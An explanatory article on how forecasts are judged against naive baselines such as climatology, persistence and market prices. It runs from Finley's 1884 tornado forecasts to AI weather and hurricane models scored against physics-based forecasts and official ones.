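# Naive baselines for AI forecasting and advice systems

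## What a baseline is and how skill over it is measured

In forecasting, a baseline is a simple, freely available forecast used as the standard for judging a new one. Examples are "tomorrow will be like today", the share of past Julys in which it rained, and the price at which traders will bet on an election. A forecaster, human or machine, is worth having only if it does better than the best of these baselines, and the margin is its skill. AI systems now forecast storms, epidemics, wars and elections, and they advise patients and investors. Their makers tend to report an accuracy or an average error, which means little by itself. To judge whether a claimed gain holds up, one has to know what the system forecast, what gain its makers claimed, which baseline was the strongest at the time, how the system did against that baseline, and how much of the result could be luck.

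Meteorologists ran into the problem long before there were computers, in a dispute about tornadoes in 1884.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

John Finley was a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service. From March to May 1884 Finley studied the day's weather maps and declared, for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, whether conditions over the next 8 or 16 hours favored tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results into one table:

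| | Tornado came | No tornado came | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's measure of success was the share of forecasts that came out right. That is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%.

Within a month a letter in *Science*, signed only "G", objected that someone ignorant of tornadoes could do about as well by predicting none all season. Saying "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, with 51 mistakes to Finley's 95. G wrote that an expert's worth lay in "the excess which is obtained over the man who knows nothing". Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G was Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, though nobody has proved it. Gilbert made the same argument under his own name a month later.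 In the passage that Halbert (2021) reprints in *Finley's Tornado Predictions*, Gilbert says the forecasts show "encouraging progress" and faults only the arithmetic, because it treats forecasts of rare and common events as equally hard.

Gilbert then proposed a better score, which leaves out the 2,680 occasions when Finley correctly forecast no tornado. On each of the remaining 123, Finley forecast a tornado, or one occurred, or both. Both happened on 28 of them, which gives a ratio of 0.228. Forecasters still use this ratio, now called the critical success index. It is practical for modern tornado warnings because, as Glahn (2005) points out, nobody knows how many correct "no" forecasts there were.

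But some hits come by luck. Tornadoes came on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so 100 warnings scattered at random would have hit 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.82 of them. Gilbert took these lucky hits away from both the top and the bottom of the ratio:

(28 − 1.82) / (123 − 1.82) = 26.18 / 121.18 = 0.216

A perfect forecaster scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

The Heidke score makes the same correction to the percentage of correct forecasts. Random warnings in Finley's proportions would have produced 1.82 hits and 2,703 × 2,752 / 2,803 = 2,653.82 correct "no" forecasts, or 2,655.64 correct forecasts in all. Finley had 2,708. The score is the share of the possible improvement over chance that Finley achieved:

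(2,708 − 2,655.64) / (2,803 − 2,655.64) = 52.36 / 147.36 = 0.355

Heidke published this skill score in 1926, but Murphy found that the mathematician Myrick Doolittle had derived it in 1888. Doolittle saw little value in it, writing that removing chance from percentages that combine tornadoes with quiet days "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce instead took the share of tornadoes that Finley predicted and subtracted the share of quiet occasions on which he raised a false alarm, which gives 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523.

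Always forecasting "no" scores exactly zero on all three measures, and Finley scores above zero. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, gives his Peirce score a standard error of 0.069, and so a 95% range of roughly 0.39 to 0.66, which means Finley did better than chance. How much he knew is harder to say, because random guessing is a weak baseline. It spreads warnings evenly over all 18 districts, whereas anyone with a record of past storms could have put more of them where tornadoes are common. One critic, Hazen, complained in 1887 that the scoring took no account of this. Halbert suspects that Finley would have done no better than such a record, but has no calculation to support this. Another critic, Curtis, scored Finley's forecasts for June 1885 and got a Gilbert score of only 0.14. Tornado reports were also patchy, so some of the 72 false alarms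 may have been storms that nobody reported.

### Why a forecaster who always says "no" is useless

Percent correct can also rise when forecasts get worse. Stephenson imagines Finley tossing a coin after each tornado forecast and keeping the forecast only on heads. About half the warnings disappear and the hits fall from 28 to 14, yet percent correct rises from 96.6% to 97.4%. Removing all the warnings would raise it to 98.2%.

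How much that costs depends on the person who needs the warning. In the usual model, protecting yourself costs an amount C, and being unprotected when the event happens costs a larger amount L. Protection is worthwhile whenever the probability of the event exceeds C/L. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces this model to Thompson in 1952. Someone who follows a yes-or-no forecast pays C for every hit and every false alarm, and L for every miss. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) uses this formula for six-hour forecasts of extreme rain, and it applies equally well to Finley's table.

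If protection costs $50 and an unprotected tornado costs $1,000, a person who never takes precautions loses 51 × $1,000 = $51,000 over the 2,803 occasions. A person who always takes them spends $140,150. Following Finley's forecasts costs 100 × $50 + 23 × $1,000 = $28,000, and following a perfect forecaster would cost $2,550. Compared with never taking precautions, Finley's forecasts save $23,000 of a possible $48,450, or about 47%. Following the 98.2% forecaster costs $51,000, the same as having no forecast, because a forecast that never changes doesn't affect anyone's decisions.

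CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research center, shows that over half the tornadoes came with a warning, but 72% of the warnings were false. The warnings still save money for anyone whose C/L, the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it prevents, is between 0.0085 and 0.28. Below that range it is cheaper to protect yourself every time, and above it, it is cheaper never to do so. This calculation overstates the warnings' value, because each district was so large that a tornado somewhere inside it would miss nearly everyone. Forecasts can also be highly accurate and have no value, and CAWCR gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

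### The free rivals

**A fixed 50%** is the weakest baseline. It needs no information and works for any yes-or-no question; with four possible answers, it becomes 25% each. Beating it shows very little skill, since a forecaster who knows only that most bills never become law will easily beat it on a list of bills.

**The base rate** is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and weather forecasters call it climatology. Estimating it requires a record of past events and a decision about which ones count as the same kind. That decision is easy in an example from Gneiting and Raftery's (2005) *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, which predicts the maximum temperature in Seattle on Independence Day by smoothing the local history of July 4 maximums. It is much harder for a war between two particular countries, and something without precedent has no base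 rate.

Gilbert took the tornado frequency from the same three months that the forecasts covered, a number that nobody had in advance. The meteorologist Henry Clayton objected to this in 1889 and wanted to use the frequency from earlier years. Murphy agrees with Clayton, because a base rate computed in hindsight understates the forecaster's skill by giving no credit for seeing that the season would be unusual.

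**Persistence**, or the no-change forecast, uses the last observed value as the prediction for the next one. It needs a series of measurements and an up-to-date reading. If an agency publishes its case counts three weeks late, a fair persistence forecast must use the latest count that was public on the day of the forecast. When the series has a yearly or weekly pattern, the seasonal naive forecast does better by repeating the value from the same point in the last cycle, such as using last December's value for this December. Neither method can predict a one-off event such as a court ruling.

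Whether persistence is harder to beat than the base rate depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Take a quantity that varies around a steady average with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between its value now and its value on the target date. Forecasting the average every time (the base rate) gives a mean squared error of σ², while forecasting no change (persistence) gives 2σ²(1 − ρ). Persistence therefore has the lower error until the target date is far enough ahead that ρ falls below one half. This makes it a strong baseline for tomorrow's temperature but a weak one for the temperature in six weeks.

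**The crowd consensus** is the mean or median of many people's forecasts. One person's errors partly cancel another's, so the consensus is usually more accurate than most of the people in it. It exists only for questions that many people have answered, so it will be missing for nearly all of the ten thousand questions a machine can answer overnight. Where it does exist, the comparison is fair only if the people and the machine made their forecasts at the same time.

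**The market price** is what traders pay for a contract that pays out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, traders put the probability at about 30%. Anyone with better information can make money by trading, which moves the price toward what they know, so the market price is usually the hardest baseline to beat. It is available only when someone has listed a contract whose wording fits the question and enough people trade it. When trading is infrequent, the last price may be days old.

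For advice, the baseline is how people would have fared without it. In 1890 Nichols, another of Finley's successors, argued that the worth of the weather service was the difference between how people fared with its forecasts and how they would have fared with weather signs and experience alone. The net benefit of a chatbot that advises patients or investors is the same kind of difference.

### Scoring a probability

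Finley said yes or no. Most modern forecasters, including most AI systems that forecast events, state a probability, and a probability of 70% is neither right nor wrong. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, solved this with a score that the US Weather Bureau had been trying out on rain forecasts. Code the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, take the gap between the forecast and the outcome, square it, and average over all the forecasts. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and the scale runs from 0 to 1. (Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so the original numbers are twice as large, and some authors still report them that way.)

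What does the base rate score? Suppose that the event happens a share p of the time, and a forecaster says q on every occasion. The penalty is (1 − q)² when the event happens and q² when it does not, so the average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the best constant forecast is the base rate, which has a Brier score of p(1 − p). A constant forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. In Finley's tornado data, p is 1.8%, and always forecasting the base rate scores 0.018. A tornado model with a Brier score of 0.02 is therefore worse than this baseline, even though its score looks nearly perfect.

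Brier illustrated the method with ten real forecasts from a run of days when it rained three times. On today's scale, the forecaster scored 0.095 and the hindsight base rate of 30% scored 0.21. A base rate of 20%, which the forecaster might have had from earlier records, would have scored 0.22. Ten forecasts are too few to prove anything, but the example shows that Clayton's objection sometimes matters little.

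The same equation shows why the Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If p is the probability a forecaster believes and q is the one they state, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) plus the square of the difference between p and q. Any misstatement therefore raises the expected penalty, and a forecaster who tries it is, in Brier's words, "fooling nobody but himself". Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if no other forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse one. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. For example, if the penalty is the gap between forecast and outcome rather than its square, someone who believes in a 30% chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q, or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is smallest at q = 0, so that person does best by forecasting that it will certainly stay dry.

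The log score is the other common choice. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and Gneiting traces it to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. It is strictly proper too. A 50% forecast costs 0.69 either way, using natural logarithms. The two scores part company when a confident forecaster gets it wrong:

| Probability given to an event that then happens | Brier score | Log score |
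|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

If a disaster happens, the Brier score for having given it a 1 in 100 chance is almost the same as for 1 in 1,000, but the log score is much worse for the lower probability. The log score also gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that happens, which no later forecasts can offset. Finley would have received that penalty 23 times, for the tornadoes that occurred when he had forecast none.

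The Brier score also corresponds to the average value of a forecast across all users if their cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) credits this result to Murphy and Richardson. For tornadoes the ratios are surely not spread evenly, because going down to the cellar is a small inconvenience compared with the harm of being caught upstairs. A small improvement in Brier score can be worth a good deal to people facing that choice.

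Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is a weaker test than either score. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

### The skill score, with an example

A skill score turns a raw score into a comparison. For any score where lower is better and perfection is zero,

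skill = 1 − S / S_baseline

where S is the forecaster's average score and S_baseline is the baseline's average on the same questions. It gives the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removes. Zero means no better than the baseline, and a negative number means worse. The Heidke score has this form, with errors counted as wrong forecasts and random guessing as the baseline, and it gives Finley 36%. Put "always no" in place of random guessing and Finley's skill is 1 − 95/51, or −86%. The forecasts have not changed at all.

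Suppose an AI system forecasts a set of yes-or-no questions, of which 33% turn out "yes", and gets a Brier score of 0.20. Forecasting the base rate of 33% for every question would score 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.221. Prediction market prices on the same questions scored 0.18.

| Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | Skill of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 50% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Base rate | 0.221 | about 10% |
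| Market price | 0.18 | −11% |

All three lines are true, so a press release could accurately quote only the top one. A reader who believed it would be worse off than if they had looked up the market price, which they could have done for free.

Gneiting and Raftery stress that a skill score is a fair comparison only if both sides answered the same questions, because some places, seasons and subjects are easier to predict than others. They also note that dividing a proper score by a baseline's score generally makes it improper, so a forecaster can gain slightly by reporting probabilities that differ from their true beliefs. For the Brier score, this advantage shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows, so it matters mostly in short contests.

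### Beating a baseline, matching it and adding to it

"The AI beat the market" is the simplest claim to check. To support it, the AI must have a lower score than the market on the same questions at the same moment, by more than luck would explain. The right way to measure luck is to calculate the difference between the two scores on each question and see how much those differences vary. Suppose the invented case had 200 questions and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.15/√200, or about 0.011, which gives the market's lead of 0.02 a 95% range from just below zero to 0.04. Because the range includes zero, it is not quite certain that the market did better for reasons other than luck. The true range is often wider than this calculation suggests, because results on related questions, such as ten about the same war, tend to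 move together and provide less evidence than results on ten independent questions.

Failing to find a difference between an AI and the market does not establish that they match, though people often infer that it does. With 50 questions instead of 200, the range would run from −0.02 to 0.06, which is consistent with an AI that is somewhat better than the market or one that is far worse. Establishing a match requires choosing a margin beforehand and showing that the whole range falls inside it. A margin of 0.01 would require at least 865 questions here, even if the two average scores were exactly equal. An AI that really matches a good crowd could be used on questions for which no crowd exists. But an AI that has seen the crowd's answer and repeats it will also match, and it will be no help on those questions because it will have nothing to copy.

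A forecaster adds information to a baseline if the two together predict better than the baseline alone, which can happen even when the forecaster scores worse than the baseline. If the AI's forecast and the market price are averaged on each question, the Brier score of the blend is 0.19, the average of the AI's 0.20 and the market's 0.18, minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between their forecasts. If they typically differ by about 24 percentage points, the blend scores about 0.175, which beats the market's 0.18. An AI that copied the market price would add nothing, because the difference would be zero. Some forecasters on the benchmark ForecastBench see the market price, so it needs a separate test for added information.

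In 1893, the German climatologist Wladimir Köppen tested whether forecasts contained information by checking whether opposite forecasts were followed by different weather. In one set of month-ahead temperature forecasts for Hamburg, cold weather followed 50% of the "warm" forecasts and 54% of the "cold" ones, so the forecasts were worthless. In a set of daily forecasts, the figures were 8% and 95%. Among Finley's tornado forecasts, a tornado followed 28% of the warnings and 0.9% of the all-clears.

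So Finley's forecasts contained information that the base rate lacked, but they scored worse because he expressed them as certainties. If each warning is treated as a 100% forecast and each all-clear as 0%, the Brier score is 0.034, nearly twice the base rate's 0.018. Replacing those values with 28% and 0.9% lowers the score to 0.0153, 14% better than the base rate. That 14% overstates the improvement because the two percentages come from the same forecasts being scored. A fair test would calculate them from the spring 1884 forecasts and apply them to the next season.

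## AI weather and hurricane models against climatology, persistence and physics-based models

Weather forecasting has more baselines than most fields. Climatology and persistence require almost no computation, physics-based models produce new forecasts several times a day, and human experts issue an official forecast for hurricanes. An AI weather model can easily beat climatology and persistence and still be useless. The hardest baseline to beat depends mostly on how far ahead the model is forecasting.

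### The best mix of climatology and persistence

Persistence beats climatology only when the correlation between today's value and the target date's value is above one half. A linear combination of the two is at least as good as either. Murphy (1992) pointed out in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* that meteorologists had long known of this combination but hardly ever used it.

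Let x be the gap between today's value and the long-term average, and y the same gap on the target date. Both have variance s², and the correlation between them is r. Now forecast y as kx, where k is a number still to be chosen. Climatology is the case k = 0, because it always predicts the average, and persistence is the case k = 1. The expected squared error is

s²(1 − 2kr + k²)

The error is s² at k = 0 and 2s²(1 − r) at k = 1. It is smallest at k = r, where it is s²(1 − r²).

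| Correlation r | Climatology | Persistence | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

(Errors are in units of s².) The mix matters most in the middle row. A new system whose error there is 15% below that of both climatology and persistence still has a larger error than the mix, a formula with only one number to estimate from earlier data.

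The best mix of climatology and persistence stays close to climatology when r is small. If today is 10 degrees warmer than normal and r is 0.2, it predicts 2 degrees warmer than normal. Any system that minimizes squared error also predicts values close to normal when the outcome is uncertain, so it can score well on average while rarely predicting extremes. The persistence formula also applies to any forecast that varies as much as the weather does, if r is the correlation between forecast and outcome. A single run of a weather model is such a forecast, so climatology beats it once that correlation drops below one half, no matter how detailed the model's physics is.

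### Up to ten days ahead

Physics-based models forecast the next few days so well that beating simple baselines such as climatology and persistence is a weak test of an AI model. Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of fluid motion and heat on a supercomputer. The usual standard is the model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). AI models instead learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next.

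WeatherBench 2, a benchmark that Google researchers released in 2023, scores AI and physics-based models on the same dates alongside climatology and persistence. One of its main tests is forecasting the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 kilometers up, which largely determines where storms go. Five days ahead, climatology's typical error (the root of the mean squared error) is a little over 80 meters. The error is about 31 meters for ECMWF's physics-based model and about 28 for GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model from 2023. An AI model with an error of 60 meters would easily beat climatology but have about twice the error of ECMWF's model. GraphCast's error is about a tenth lower than that of ECMWF's model, which is a much more informative result than its larger gain over climatology.

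The 31 meters comes from a single run of ECMWF's model, which is not the strongest baseline. By day ten, a single run's error is nearly as large as climatology's. ECMWF also runs its model dozens of times from slightly different starting points. The average of this ensemble is less extreme than a single run, as the best mix is, so its squared error is lower, and at the longer lead times it beats GraphCast on this test. GraphCast beat the single run on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. GenCast, a later DeepMind model that produces its own ensemble, was compared with the harder baseline of ECMWF's full ensemble and beat it on more than 97% of 1,320 such combinations. These counts overstate the amount of evidence, because temperature at one altitude on day five is hardly independent of temperature just above it on day six, but they do make luck an unlikely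 explanation.

These were backtests, run on past events whose outcomes were already known. In February 2025, ECMWF began running its own AI model, AIFS, operationally alongside its physics-based model and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. DeepMind has since released *WeatherNext 3*, which gives hourly forecasts on a finer grid than earlier AI models and takes in recent satellite images directly.

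That last change affects how much the AI models depend on physics-based models. Earlier AI models learned from "analyses" and started each forecast from one. Analyses are complete maps of the atmosphere that weather agencies make by combining observations with a physics-based model. Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center makes the same point in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). An AI model that beats the physics-based model is more accurate, but an agency that switched off its physics-based model would also lose the analyses that most of the AI models need.

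### How the National Hurricane Center defines skill

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues an official forecast every six hours for each storm in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, predicting the storm's position and top wind speed up to five days ahead. After each season, it scores these forecasts, and the models its forecasters consulted, against baselines built from climatology and persistence.

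The baseline for a storm's track is CLIPER5, short for climatology and persistence over five days. It predicts the path from the storm's present motion and the behavior of past storms, and uses no information about the surrounding atmosphere. The baseline for intensity, meaning the top wind speed, is Decay-SHIFOR5, which works similarly and then weakens the storm wherever CLIPER5's track crosses land. NHC measures skill with the skill score from the previous section, applied to distances and wind speeds.

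The 2025 Atlantic season shows why NHC compares its forecasts with a baseline. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, put the average error of the official five-day intensity forecasts at 20.4 knots, 50% more than the 13.6 knots of the previous five years. The baseline's error rose even more, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, so official skill at five days increased from 32% to 46%. The baseline did worse because the storms were unusually hard to predict. Three of them reached Category 5, the top of the scale.

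Some critics argued that CLIPER5 doesn't measure how hard a season was to forecast, and wanted a tougher baseline, such as the average of several models. NHC tested this claim for 1990–2009 and found that CLIPER5's yearly error explained 67% of the variation in official track errors one day ahead, but only 23% at five days. Cangialosi and colleagues call the baselines "suitable, if imperfect" over a season and warn against relying on them for a single storm. The baselines work well enough for comparing seasons, but they are far too easy a test of whether a new model is worth having, because nearly every model forecasts tracks better than they do.

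AI models used to forecast a storm's track well but not its intensity. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) tested four early AI models, including GraphCast, on the 2023 season using NHC's scoring procedure. Their track errors were comparable to those of the best operational models, but their intensity errors were larger than those of the climatology-and-persistence baseline because their forecasts nearly always showed the storm weakening within the first day.

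### Google DeepMind's hurricane model in 2025 and 2026

DeepMind then trained a model on both global weather maps and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts of track, intensity and wind structure are about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That result comes from tests on storms from 2023 and 2024. NHC's 2025 figures are a better check, because forecasters received the model's output before anyone knew where the storms would go. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 kilometers), and all forecasts in a column are scored on the same occasions.

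| Track forecast, 2025 | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPER5 (baseline) | 293.5 | 428.8 | 230.9 | 403.7 |
| US global physics-based model | 128.6 | 362.3 | 78.2 | 159.1 |
| European physics-based model | 102.7 | 174.5 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| HCCA (weighted blend of models) | 87.4 | 162.4 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| Official NHC forecast | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
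| DeepMind | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Number of forecasts | 103 | 59 | 87 | 49 |

At three days, DeepMind's skill relative to CLIPER5 was 77% in the Atlantic and 80% in the eastern Pacific, compared with 72% and 77% for the official forecasts. DeepMind's three-day error was 18% lower than the official error in the Atlantic and 14% lower in the eastern Pacific, a larger gap than the comparison with CLIPER5 suggests. At five days, its error was 22% lower in the eastern Pacific but 3% higher in the Atlantic, where HCCA did best.

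The same figures support the "extra day" claim against the European physics-based model, whose two-day Atlantic error of 65.2 miles is almost the same as DeepMind's three-day error of 66.5 miles. The official forecasts reached an error of 66.5 miles at about 63 hours, so DeepMind's gain over them was only about 9 hours in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific it was about 15 hours. DeepMind's entry is also the average of an ensemble, while the European one is a single run, and averaging reduces error a great deal. The ensemble average of the US global model had a five-day Atlantic error of 192 miles, against 362 for its single run. DeepMind's error was lower than that of the US ensemble average too.

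The gain is less consistent for intensity. DeepMind's three-day error in the Atlantic was 14.6 knots, the same as the official forecast's and less than half the baseline's 31.0. In the eastern Pacific its error was 12.9 knots, worse than the official forecast's 10.5 and the 12.0 of one of NOAA's specialized physics-based hurricane models. DeepMind's own chart of progress in intensity forecasting uses an older hurricane model, HWRF, as the comparison, and HWRF had the larger error in both basins.

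Cangialosi and colleagues give case counts but no margins of error for these averages, and the counts overstate the amount of independent evidence. The 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic come from at most 11 storms, because DeepMind's output was missing for the first two of the season's 13, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. A 3% difference in such a sample could easily be due to chance. The track advantage at three days is more convincing because it appeared in both oceans, and then again the next year.

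The 2026 figures are preliminary. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports results through September 6, compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. In those results, DeepMind had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model and beat the official forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were more accurate than both. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that DeepMind still led on track in mid-October. Most of this evidence comes from the Pacific, which had a record number of hurricanes. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) records only one in the Atlantic.

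The storm Isaias struck Destin, Florida, in October. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the landfall correctly to within a few hours, while the European and US physics-based ensembles put it too far west and at least a day too late. The forecast was impressive, but it was for only one storm, and most news stories about AI and hurricanes now use Isaias as their example.

Many of the people evaluating the model are also connected to it. Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez are co-authors of DeepMind's paper, and so is Wallace Hogsett, whose company produced the Isaias analysis. This is hardly a reason to distrust their results, since anyone can recompute the errors from public data, but an outside check is useful. Brian Tang's group at the University at Albany did one on 385 storms worldwide between June 2022 and May 2026. 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), a Taiwanese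 news report, says the model beat the US government's hurricane model at every lead time from one to five days and roughly matched human forecasters beyond the first day. It also says that for storms that strengthen very fast, the model was as reliable as existing tools and raised fewer false alarms.

The Albany result, "roughly matched", is weaker than Franklin's, but both can be right because they cover different oceans and years, and much of the Albany period predates the model's live use. The official forecast is also not independent of the model. NHC's forecasters have been able to consult AI models since June 2025, and in 2026 NHC added DeepMind's to some of its standard blends. An official forecast that matches the model may therefore be partly based on it, while an official track forecast that is less accurate than the model's suggests that forecasters gave the model too little weight.

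They may have had a reason, since NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy for consistency. An evacuation is hard to run when the forecast swings back and forth every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were well below the official ones, but its forecasts jumped around while NHC's moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Average error, the measure used in every comparison above, does not reflect how consistent a model is from one forecast to the next.

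DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the best competing forecasts available, except in the five-day Atlantic forecasts of 2025, but its advantage was smaller than the company's comparison suggests. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the experts' in one ocean and less accurate in the other.

This success doesn't extend to AI models in general. ECMWF's AI model also beat the official track forecasts in 2025, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes its intensity forecasts as showing basically no skill. ECMWF's physics-based model also showed no skill in the eastern Pacific, where its three-day intensity error was 20.3 knots, compared with 19.3 for the baseline. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the AI model's intensity error to a third of its previous level in a backtest on 2025 storms.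 The correction does not yet cover the ensemble version, which forecasters use more.

### Three weeks ahead, climatology is the hard one

Beyond about two weeks, small errors in the starting conditions have grown so much that a single model run is of little use for predicting the weather on a particular day. The remaining predictability comes from slow influences such as ocean temperatures. At this range, climatology replaces the physics-based model as the harder baseline to beat. *Deep learning for post-processing global probabilistic forecasts on sub-seasonal time scales*, a 2023 paper, calls climatology "exceedingly simple, yet often competitive".

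*SubseasonalClimateUSA* (2021) scored forecasts of temperature and rainfall over the United States three to six weeks ahead. A single run of ECMWF's model, even after correction for its average bias, had an error 31% to 43% larger than climatology's, depending on the task. This is close to what the algebra above predicts for a forecast that varies as much as the weather but has no correlation with it. Such a forecast has twice climatology's squared error, and so a root-mean-square error 41% larger.

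It is fairer to run the physics-based model many times and state probabilities. In ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, a live competition that began in 2025, entrants submit weekly probability forecasts of temperature, air pressure and rainfall around the world for the third and fourth weeks ahead. They divide the historical range at each place into five equally likely bands, such as from coldest to warmest, and give a probability for each. Climatology assigns 20% to every band.

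The score, called the ranked probability score, adds up four Brier scores, one for the chance of falling below each boundary between bands. Climatology's average is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.8

Suppose a forecaster expects a warm week and gives the five bands, from coldest to warmest, probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. If those are the true chances, the expected score is 0.735, a skill of 8% over climatology. If the bands are equally likely, the expected score is 0.865, a skill of −8%. The forecaster loses as much skill when the expected warm signal doesn't exist as they gain when it does. This is why many sophisticated systems have negative skill at this range, and why a positive skill of a few percent is respectable.

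In the first season, September to November 2025, the entry MicroDuet came first for every variable at both lead times. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that it finished ahead of 34 teams, the physics-based models of six government agencies, the average of those six, and three of ECMWF's AI models. The ranking does not show how many of the 34 teams beat the flat 20% forecast, which matters more for deciding whether to trust AI at this range. A season of weekly forecasts is also not a large sample, because the same ocean conditions can favor the same system for months.

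The winner, MicroDuet, applies machine-learned corrections to ECMWF's existing forecasts. In an earlier contest, the Subseasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo II, a simple correction of the standard US physics-based model also beat the best competitor, cutting the error of temperature forecasts for weeks five and six by 9.3%, compared with 8.5%. ECMWF has since entered *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), an AI model built for subseasonal forecasting, under a scoring system in which climatology scores zero.

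### Record-breaking weather

Average scores mostly reflect ordinary days. A heat wave more extreme than any in the training data is a harder test for an AI model than for a physics-based one, because the physics-based model uses equations of motion that still apply.

In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang, Sebastian Engelke and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's physics-based model on days that broke local records for heat, cold or wind. The physics-based model was more accurate at nearly every lead time, although the AI models often beat it in ordinary weather. The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and their errors were larger when the record was broken by a wider margin.

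Scoring only the days on which a record fell favors any model that predicts records too often, but that bias doesn't explain why the AI models also predicted too few records overall. Part of the cause is probably that minimizing squared error makes forecasts less extreme. Another part is a lack of examples. Researchers including Y. Qiang Sun and Pedram Hassanzadeh retrained an AI model after deleting every hurricane of Category 3 or above from its data, and it could no longer forecast Category 5 storms. When they deleted the strong storms from only one ocean, the model kept some ability to forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from storms in other oceans.

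Each model in Zhang's comparison dates from 2022 or 2023 and gives a single forecast. Newer systems generate many scenarios, which don't all have to be close to the average, and DeepMind now runs 1,000 for each storm to catch rare ones. The company says its model helped NHC predict the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa before it hit Jamaica in 2025. Melissa was one of three Category 5 storms in the Atlantic that year, and over the whole season DeepMind's three-day intensity forecasts there were as accurate as the experts'. But the training data included similar storms, so these results don't show how well the model would forecast a storm more extreme than any on record. The Albany group also found that the model's scenarios are too close together and that it tends to underestimate a storm's peak strength, which could lead a town not to evacuate when it should.

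## Machine-learning time-series models against the last observed value

Persistence is often the hardest simple baseline to beat for exchange rates, shop sales and electricity prices. Economists discovered this in the early 1980s, and machine-learning researchers have rediscovered it several times since. Unlike the weather, which obeys known physical laws and keeps returning to a seasonal average, these series obey no such laws, and some have no average to return to.

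### Random walks and exchange rates

In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step that averages zero. If the steps have variance σ², persistence, which uses today's value as the forecast, has an expected squared error of hσ² when forecasting h steps ahead. A forecast that differs from today's value by d has an expected squared error of hσ² + d², so any departure from persistence makes the forecast worse on average. The textbook chapter *Some simple forecasting methods* says that persistence "works remarkably well" for many economic and financial series, most of which are only approximately random walks.

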